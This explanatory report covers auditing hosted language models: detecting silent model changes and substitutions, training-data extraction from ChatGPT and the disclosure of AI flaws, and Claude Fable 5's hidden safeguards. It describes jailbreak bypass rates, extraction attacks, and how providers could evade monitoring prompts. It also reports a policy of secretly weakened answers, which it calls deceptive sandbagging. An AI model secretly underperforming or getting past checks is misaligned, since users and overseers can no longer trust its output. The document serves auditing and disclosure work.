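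| Share of sensitive questions answered | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with a popular bypass | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the same bypass | 100% | 96% |

By June, the March figures made GPT-4 look much less safe than it was, and GPT-3.5 perhaps slightly safer. (GPT-3.5's rise on the plain questions is only six questions, so it's weaker evidence.)

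The study became famous for an apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique written as the paper spread online, tested 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". The apparent collapse came from this change in guessing rather than a loss of ability.

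Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the same as guessing. The March version now did well on both kinds of number, probably because the critics had left out composites with small factors, which are the easiest to rule out. But most of the fall still came from a change in behavior, because the June version stopped following the researchers' instruction to reason step by step. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%.

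The coding results had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With those marks stripped out, the share rose from 52% to 70%.

The objection is weaker against the safety results, because when a model starts answering questions it used to decline, the user gets the answers whether or not its abilities have changed. The study can't show that models change secretly, since OpenAI had labelled the two versions with their dates.

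### Testing whether two models are the same

When a provider doesn't label changes to its model, a customer has to detect them from the replies alone. A model rarely gives the same long answer twice, so two different replies don't show that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as comparing two distributions, meaning the full range of replies each system gives and how often it gives them.

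The tester chooses some prompts and collects replies to them from a trusted reference copy and from the API. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that both sets come from the same distribution. To measure how far apart they are, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two replies from the reference, y and y′ are two from the API, and E means the average over many pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two replies are. The formula measures how much more replies from the same source resemble each other than replies from different sources do.

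Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the API answers "yes" 70% of the time. Let the kernel be 1 when two replies match exactly and 0 when they don't.

- Two reference replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two API replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- One of each match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

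So MMD² = 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. Had the two systems been identical, the result would have been zero.

Even for identical systems, the MMD calculated from a sample is almost never exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance could produce. In a permutation test, the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, often 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

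In the example, suppose the tester collects ten replies from each system and gets nine "yes" answers from one and seven from the other. About 58% of shuffles would produce a gap at least that wide, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the tester instead collects 100 replies from each and gets 90 and 70 "yes" answers, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would produce a gap at least that wide.

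Exact matching works for yes-or-no questions but not for paragraphs, because a small sample may contain no two identical paragraphs. Gao and colleagues got better results from a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of one). Because this kernel compares the sources one position at a time, it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. For example, it gives an MMD of zero if one model writes only "yes yes" and "no no", equally often, and another writes only "yes no" and "no yes", equally often, though real models seldom differ so neatly.

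### What the equality test found

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and collected an average of ten continuations of each. The test's power, the share of real differences it detects, had a median of 77.4% across versions they had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical signature).

Results varied widely around that median. The table shows how often the test detected two levels of quantisation, where fewer bits mean heavier compression. The test also wrongly flagged unaltered copies about 5% of the time.

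| Model | Compressed to 4 bits | Compressed to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test detected every such swap except between some Llama models, where it still succeeded about 75% of the time.

The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, counting each model offered by each provider as one endpoint. Nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models through these endpoints. Eleven of the 31 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. One of Perplexity's differed from the genuine Llama about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

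The researchers used a 1% threshold, which would produce about 0.3 false alarms among 31 honest endpoints, so chance can't explain 11 failures. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a failure, and differences in serving software can also produce one. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, given the figures for 8-bit compression. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company.

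Failing an equality test also doesn't mean that the endpoint is less safe. With two possible answers, MMD² is twice the square of the difference between the two models' rates of giving either one. If the rate of harmful replies tripled from 1% to 3%, MMD² would be only 0.0008, a hundredth of the value in the yes-or-no example. A harmless change of writing style could raise it much more. Equality tests are therefore best used to decide when to repeat a safety test.

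### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can quietly save money by sending a fraction *r* of requests to a cheaper model. The difference between the two distributions is then multiplied by *r*, and MMD² by *r*². Sending 20% of requests elsewhere cuts MMD² to 4% of its full value, so the tester needs roughly 25 times as many replies. Cai and colleagues tested this with a quantised Llama model. When only 20% of the replies came from the quantised copy, the equality test flagged the mixture about as often as it would mistakenly flag a service that made no substitution.

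Simpler checks did no better against quantisation. Trained classifiers correctly distinguished a quantised model's text from the original model's about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a line in the hidden instructions could make it give another model's name. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

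*API-TAIL (2026)*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a newer method that looks for individual replies that don't fit. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. These settings shift all the replies together, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd ones. The method therefore measures how surprising each reply would be coming from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain extreme.

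The company tested this on two open-weight models, with 200 requests per audit and a tenth of the replies coming from a substitute model. The method detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Where the company compared the two methods, an equality test adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings detected no substitutions. But the new method also detected none when the substitute was an earlier Qwen model, served by its own developer with default settings. This matters because a provider might already have an older version of the same model available to use as a substitute.

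*Which Model Is Actually Serving You? (2026)* also shows that honest changes are hard to tell from substitution. Its audit of gateways, services that pass requests on to models from many companies, flagged 78% of complete substitutions and only 8% of small changes in temperature. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the model was the same and only the amount of reasoning had changed. A customer who gets a flag should ask the provider for an explanation before accusing it of fraud.

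Secure hardware could show more directly which model is answering. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and give the customer proof of which software and weights are running there. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way cut total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. But the provider has to agree to use it, and a provider that substitutes models has little reason to agree.

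### Fingerprinting and the resale market

Equality testing checks whether a reply came from the claimed model. Fingerprinting tries to identify an unknown model by asking it a fixed set of questions and finding the closest match in a library of replies from known models.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used fingerprinting to check "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed the fingerprint check. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose replies looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

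In safety tests, resellers' versions of a model sometimes scored lower for harmfulness than the official model and sometimes higher. On one set of harmful requests combined with a bypass, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. With another bypass, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, against 0.02 for the official model. A researcher who tested through a reseller could have published a score that was too low or too high because the official model did not produce it.

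To check the methods, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce about one false failure, so most of the 11 failures are probably real mismatches. The identity of the substitute is less certain, because a fingerprint can match only models in the library.

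A reseller's model can pass the fingerprint check and still behave differently from the official version. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam on which the official version scored 84%. The researchers don't know why.

### Watching a closed model for changes

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a reference copy of their closed models, so an outsider can't test whether the API serves the genuine one. But the same statistics work if the reference is a set of replies the tester collected earlier from the same service. The null hypothesis is then that the model hasn't changed since.

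The cheapest version uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. These carry far more information than the one token the model picks. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the log probabilities. The values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over many requests, again with a permutation test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for equality testing. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single extra step of training.

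Researchers tested 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At a 5% threshold, hourly tests would produce about 440 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they required a far larger jump before flagging a change. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which made up most of the sample. None was in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

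Most services don't return log probabilities. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, did so. They therefore looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word every time. On these prompts it varies between the two, and even a tiny change to the model can make it give the same one every time.

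The tester sends short random prompts three times each and keeps any that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts and sends each prompt three times a day. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two answers will give three identical answers to a single prompt on a quarter of days, but to all five prompts only about once in 1,000 days. The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One was Together AI's switch between Mistral models, which the changelog confirms.

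Neither method can show what changed or whether the change affects safety, and neither can detect a substitution made before the first sample. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep its answers to them constant. Selective changes are a bigger problem for safety testers, because a new filter on questions about viruses wouldn't alter the reply to a monitoring prompt like the letter "x". Providers do make changes without telling users, as Anthropic did when it degraded some Claude Fable 5 answers.

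Testers should combine the two kinds of test. A cheap monitor can run all the time and trigger a full safety test whenever it detects a change. Testers should also repeat a fixed set of safety prompts on a schedule, to catch changes that affect only sensitive topics. These repeated tests are expensive, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful replies from 5% to 10% requires about 435 prompts in each round.

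Chat windows are harder to monitor than APIs because they don't normally let users set the temperature or see log probabilities. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution (2026)* uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display.

### What attackers can learn from the same tests

Identifying a model lets a buyer check a seller's claim about which model is answering, but it also lets an attacker choose weaknesses that others have already found in that model. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can practise on a downloaded copy before attacking the real product.

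How much an attacker gains depends on whether the product already names its model. If a service advertises "Llama-3 70B", attackers can already look up that model's known weaknesses, so a test that confirms the claim helps them little. A bank may not disclose which model its customer-service chatbot uses, and fingerprinting could then save an attacker considerable time. Even then, the attacker could instead try published bypasses and see which ones work. A buyer who suspects that the provider has substituted a different model has no similarly easy alternative, so these tests probably help buyers more than attackers.

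Providers face a harder choice with log probabilities. These allow the cheapest and most sensitive monitoring, but researchers have also used them to reconstruct prompts and work out details of a model's internal design. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted a related feature after such work. Restrictions like these protect the provider's secrets but also make it harder for customers to notice when the model has changed.

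## The ChatGPT training-data leak and how flaws are reported

AI companies keep their training data and their models' internal design secret. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and five universities used ordinary API access to get ChatGPT to reproduce some of its training data, including people's contact details. The team reports in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) that it spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that the ChatGPT model it tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had memorised word for word.

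The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and a website's terms of service. The longest ran to more than 4,000 characters. The researchers also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and found memorised ones in 16.9%. These outputs came from an exploit, an attack that takes advantage of a flaw, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. Chatbots often invent phone numbers, but 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details contained real ones, so someone harvesting details this way could have trusted most of the results.

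The researchers could confirm only details that also appeared in public web text, so everything they confirmed was already online. If ChatGPT had memorised anything from private sources, their method would have missed it.

### How the researchers proved it

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues couldn't check directly whether the chatbot had memorised a passage or invented it. Instead, they combined four public collections of text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte searchable index. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or roughly 37 words, matched the index exactly.

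The researchers chose 50 tokens by looking at news articles written after the largest collections were complete. Apart from direct quotations, these articles never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the older text, so they doubled that number to be safe. They also excluded repetitive text, such as lists of numbers, that could match by accident.

This test produces few false alarms but misses a lot. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online, while the index had caught only 70.

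They also wanted to know how much more ChatGPT had memorised. Comparing the overlap between two searches, as with a model's forbidden topics, gives too low a total here because a model produces some passages far more often than others. Nasr and colleagues used a method called Good–Turing estimation instead. In its simplest form,

chance that the next passage is new ≈ passages seen exactly once / all passages drawn, counting repeats

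If 1,000 draws include 900 passages that came up only once, the next draw has about a 90% chance of producing a new passage, so the search is far from complete. In ChatGPT's case, more than 93% of the distinct passages had come up only once.

Extending this calculation gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens. The researchers thought the true number was far higher, because the same method had needed about 500 million examples from a smaller open model to reach a stable estimate. If ChatGPT followed that model's pattern, it had memorised hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This figure is an informed guess, unlike the 10,000 passages, which are solid evidence.

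### Why ordinary tests missed it

A standard test for memorisation is to prompt a model with random snippets of web text and measure how much of its output is copied. ChatGPT looked very safe on this test. Only 0.02% of its output was copied, compared with at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI hadn't trained for conversation. The exploit raised ChatGPT's rate about 150-fold.

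Another standard test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues correctly. Nasr and colleagues tried this with 1,000 passages they had already recovered from ChatGPT. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them, while the Instruct model completed 75%. Training ChatGPT to behave like a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it, so even a tester who knew which passages to try would have missed more than 90% of them.

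Running more of the standard tests would not have helped much either, because their prompts were unlike the ones that exposed this fault.

Several independent researchers also stumbled on the exploit in August 2023 but didn't realise that the text came from training data. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox had noticed similar behaviour in April and assumed the model had made up the replies. Recognising the leak required an index to compare the text with.

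### The private report and the 90-day wait

Nasr and colleagues followed coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security in which researchers report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed time. Their own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates:

- On 11 July 2023, one of them noticed the odd behaviour while working on something else.
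- On 31 July, they matched the output to a public dataset.
- On 30 August, they sent OpenAI a draft of their paper.
- On 28 November, after the customary 90 days, they published it.

OpenAI worked with the researchers on a fix, and by the time the paper came out, the company was filtering the kind of request they had used. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a violation of its terms. OpenAI hadn't commented publicly when CPO Magazine covered the paper, so users had no official explanation of what had leaked or how completely the company had fixed the flaw.

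### Blocking an exploit without fixing the weakness

The researchers warned that such a filter would stop their exploit without fixing the underlying weakness. They compared the weakness to a flaw in a database program that lets attackers insert their own commands. A firewall can block every request that contains one particular command, but attackers can use another until someone rewrites the program. ChatGPT's weakness was that it had memorised a lot of text and that unusual inputs could make it stop behaving like a chatbot.

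They were proved right in January 2024, when Dropbox's engineers found that a variant of the exploit got past the filter and drew memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The engineers told OpenAI on 24 January, and OpenAI had blocked the variant by 29 January. The response was quick, but OpenAI had again blocked a type of request and left the memorised text in the model. In 2025, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, by Nasr, Rando and colleagues, reported two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models.

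Removing the weakness itself is much harder. Models are more likely to memorise text that they see many times, but deleting duplicates from the training data made little difference in one test. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained with duplicates and one without, and estimated almost the same amount of recoverable text in each, about 6.76 million sequences. The clean-up was probably too coarse, because it missed repeated passages inside otherwise different documents.

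Two years after the first paper, the problem remained. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced almost exactly in a single run, and how many bypass attempts it took to start the extraction.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Bypass attempts |
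|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures don't rank the models reliably. They also chose a book that another model was known to have memorised unusually well. Most of their experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

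The researchers told all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, though the researchers don't say whether their report influenced that. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) later made the more dramatic claim that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Cooper, who also worked on the 2023 study, disputes that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. But the headline measure counted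 matches of only five words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also sampled about 100 times as much text as each book contained, using prompts with detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording. A common phrase could therefore count as memorised, and a single match counted everywhere the phrase appeared in the book.

Some evidence suggests that chance does not explain the whole 85–90% figure. GPT-4o scored only about 7% on the same measure without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on machine-written stories raised scores only slightly. But neither comparison shows how much of the figure is due to chance. Cooper went public because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite it, and the 50-token rule would have given them a smaller but much safer number.

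### A proposal for reporting flaws

Flaws often affect several models because developers train them in similar ways and on similar data. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, had to contact four companies about one method. Breitenbach and Wood report that the Dropbox variant of the 2023 exploit also worked on popular open-source models, although Nasr and colleagues believed the original exploit was specific to one ChatGPT model.

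In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a reporting system for such flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them summarise it in Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It has three main parts:

- **A standard flaw report.** The tester records which system was involved, when the problem occurred, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For bad outputs, the report should also give a failure rate.
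- **Flaw bounties.** Companies already pay for reports of security bugs. The proposal would extend these payments to safety problems, and pair them with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This central body would receive each report and pass it to every affected developer, as well as to others who could help, such as companies that host models.

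The failure rate is especially useful in a flaw report because a developer who receives only one screenshot can't tell whether the flaw appears every time or once in 10,000 tries, and may close the case after failing to reproduce it.

Some of the same researchers then built a working version. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when a competitor's model probably has the same flaw.

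FLARE-AI turns a single form with six required fields into a report that software can read. It then suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw. The reporter decides who receives the report, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, because a central store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. A working exploit sent to a dozen organisations could still leak from any of them. That risk seems worth taking when every recipient has something to fix, but it is a good reason to keep the list short.

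### Who accepts reports

When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It is connected to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and contact affected companies where warranted (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*).

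The developers' own channels vary widely. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed the main ones in August to see how each company handles reports of bypasses.

| Developer | Where to report a bypass | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for Claude Fable 5 | Unpaid, no secrecy agreement; researchers may tell other developers and publish once timing is agreed |
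| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | Private bounty | Acceptance and a secrecy agreement required |
| OpenAI, biological and similar weapons | Private bounty | Acceptance and a secrecy agreement required |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No guarantee of a reply |
| Meta | None identified | Excludes bypasses from its security programme |

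Barton-Cooper reports emailing SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a bypass that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply. Both writers have a stake in this, since they find bypasses and Gleave runs FAR.AI. But the companies' published rules support most of their description.

Secrecy agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a bypass for weapons questions before the company has fixed it could do serious harm. But Anthropic's agreement for its private bounty forbids researchers from disclosing even bypasses the company has fixed, unless it consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that these agreements don't clearly let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. That undermines the main purpose of a coordination centre. They also suggest that some companies may prefer not to acknowledge reports, since a record of a known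 danger could help someone sue them later.

OpenAI announced that it had made its biology bounty permanent in 2026 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. That March it had also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems such as AI agents that attackers can hijack. A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). That rule makes reports easy to check, but it excludes attacks that still matter. An attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about ten agents if tried on 100.

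The public programme excludes bypasses. It may reward other flaws that could directly harm users, if the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2023 leak might not have met that condition. Filtering one kind of request is a discrete step, but nobody could have given OpenAI a short list of steps for removing a gigabyte of memorised text from its model.

Smaller companies do less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

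### The comparison with software

Software security has a shared catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly reported flaw its own number. By April 2026 it held about 327,000 records, and 502 organisations could add to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An entry usually lists the affected versions of a program, so a company can check whether it runs one of them and install the fixed version. The CERT Coordination Center can also issue CVE numbers for AI flaws, but these flaws are harder to describe by listing affected versions.

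One difficulty is agreeing on what counts as a flaw. People disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a given question about viruses, for example, whereas everyone agrees that a program shouldn't expose its password file. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope, and proposes a formal step for judging which reports are valid. This definition requires developers to state the purpose and scope clearly.

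Flaws are also harder to locate in a machine-learning model than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code and rewrite them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that because data shapes a model, its weaknesses are often hard to identify precisely even when they are easy to exploit. Software patches can be incomplete too, but engineers can inspect the code they changed.

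Then someone has to check the fix. Suppose an attack worked half the time before a fix and fails five times in a row afterwards. If nothing had changed, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so the fix probably did something. Showing that the attack now works less than 1% of the time takes about 300 failed tries. Neither result shows whether a reworded version of the attack would fail too, and Dropbox got past OpenAI's first filter by rewording the attack.

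When the provider of a hosted AI service, such as OpenAI, changes a filter, the change can protect every user at once, whereas people often leave ordinary software unpatched for months. But the provider can also withdraw the filter without notice, so a report marked "fixed" needs a date and a test that someone can repeat later.

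## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

A provider can also add a safeguard without showing users when it takes effect. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a policy of secretly giving weaker help with some kinds of AI research. The company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after many researchers complained.

### From 9 to 11 June

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few vetted partners, but has extra safeguards for public use. The launch announcement listed three kinds of request that would trigger these safeguards: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). For these, Anthropic used a visible fallback, passing flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user.

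A fourth kind appeared only in the model's 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the next day, quotes the passage in full. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness for "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models across many computers. Users would get no fallback and no message. Anthropic gave three examples of how it would do this:

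- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weight changes, which a company can apply to some requests and not others.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An affected organisation that sent an average amount of traffic would have had hidden limits on roughly 30% of its requests. For one that sent ten times the average, the share would have been roughly 3%.

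Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop developers willing to break it. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company later clarified that it was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries.

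Objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from its regular critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back.

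Some critics objected to the restriction itself, and others mainly to the secrecy. The researcher Nathan Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't simply used a filter to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects.

On 10 June, Anthropic told journalists that it would make the safeguards visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), whose list of changes is dated 11 June, describes the new arrangement. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and the user gets a notice. The API blocks flagged requests and returns a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback.

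In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting AI research altogether.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained its original choice in a post that Willison reproduces: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Attackers who get an open refusal learn that their request was blocked. They can change the request, try again, and gradually work out what the safeguard blocks. Automated searches for bypasses depend on this kind of feedback. In 2025, researchers showed that they could approximate the rules of a commercial filter from its responses for under $85.

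When a safeguard is hidden, attackers get a reply that looks like an honest effort and have to judge whether it is worse than it should be. They will therefore have trouble finding out which requests trigger the safeguard, so the company can limit it to requests close to the ones it wants to stop. Anthropic said that this had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

It's less clear how well this would work against a large foreign lab. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one commenter predicted that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn to recognise the weakened answers, and would then treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare the answers with. That doubt seems reasonable if the answers are only slightly worse. Even if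 the first commenter is right, the hidden safeguards would still delay the lab by a few hours compared with an open refusal, which it would recognise immediately.

The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards, if hiding them works better. One good reason not to hide them is that people also use the model for defence. A programmer who asked it to look for flaws in some code and unknowingly got a weakened search might conclude that the code was safe. Hidden limits on AI research can mislead honest users in the same way, though usually with less at stake.

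### What honest users lose

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes how hidden safeguards could affect a small developer. Ready runs a travel app and trains some of the models that rank its results. If Claude gave bad advice on that work, Ready couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

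An auditor has the same difficulty with a low score. Safety researchers had a further reason to worry, because much of their work involves training models and closely resembles frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many of its writer's friends in the field. Almost none could tell whether their research would set off the safeguard, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5.

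Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Users helped Anthropic improve its earlier filters by complaining about needless refusals, but they can't report mistakes they can't see. The company could also widen a hidden safeguard over time, and users might notice only that the model seemed worse.

Anthropic's figure of 0.03% means that the safeguard flagged 300 of every million requests, but it doesn't measure how often the safeguard made mistakes. Suppose that only 100 of the million requests involved frontier development. At least 200 of the 300 flags, or two-thirds, would then be wrong. Yet the safeguard would have wrongly flagged only about 0.02% of harmless requests, so "very few false positives" would still be a fair description.

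People who were never flagged could also lose confidence in the model. thezvi argues that making users worry about 3% of queries does more harm than openly downgrading 0.3% of them, a rate ten times Anthropic's estimate. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument is persuasive because someone who gets a notice can switch to another model, while someone who only suspects a limit may waste hours checking good answers.

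thezvi also defends Anthropic on one point. Every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, often without users noticing. But a weakness that comes from training is present whenever anyone tests the model, so a good benchmark can measure it. A safeguard that acts only on certain requests may never affect the benchmark and still affect a customer's work.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* finds that the safeguard conflicted with Anthropic's own published principles. Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, says Claude should make clear when it isn't doing its best instead of "deceptively sandbagging" (secretly underperforming). The safeguard overrode that principle without any change to the constitution. Forethought warns that a company could use similar methods to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject, or more favourable to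 one government, and could apply them to a small group of users. Outsiders would struggle to detect such changes. They knew about this policy because Anthropic had disclosed it, though deep in a long document.

### How hard hidden limits are to detect

Suppose that Fable 5 would normally complete 80% of some set of programming tasks, and that a hidden safeguard cuts this to 70%. To detect the difference, a tester would compare the restricted model with an unrestricted copy. If the two success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

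*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

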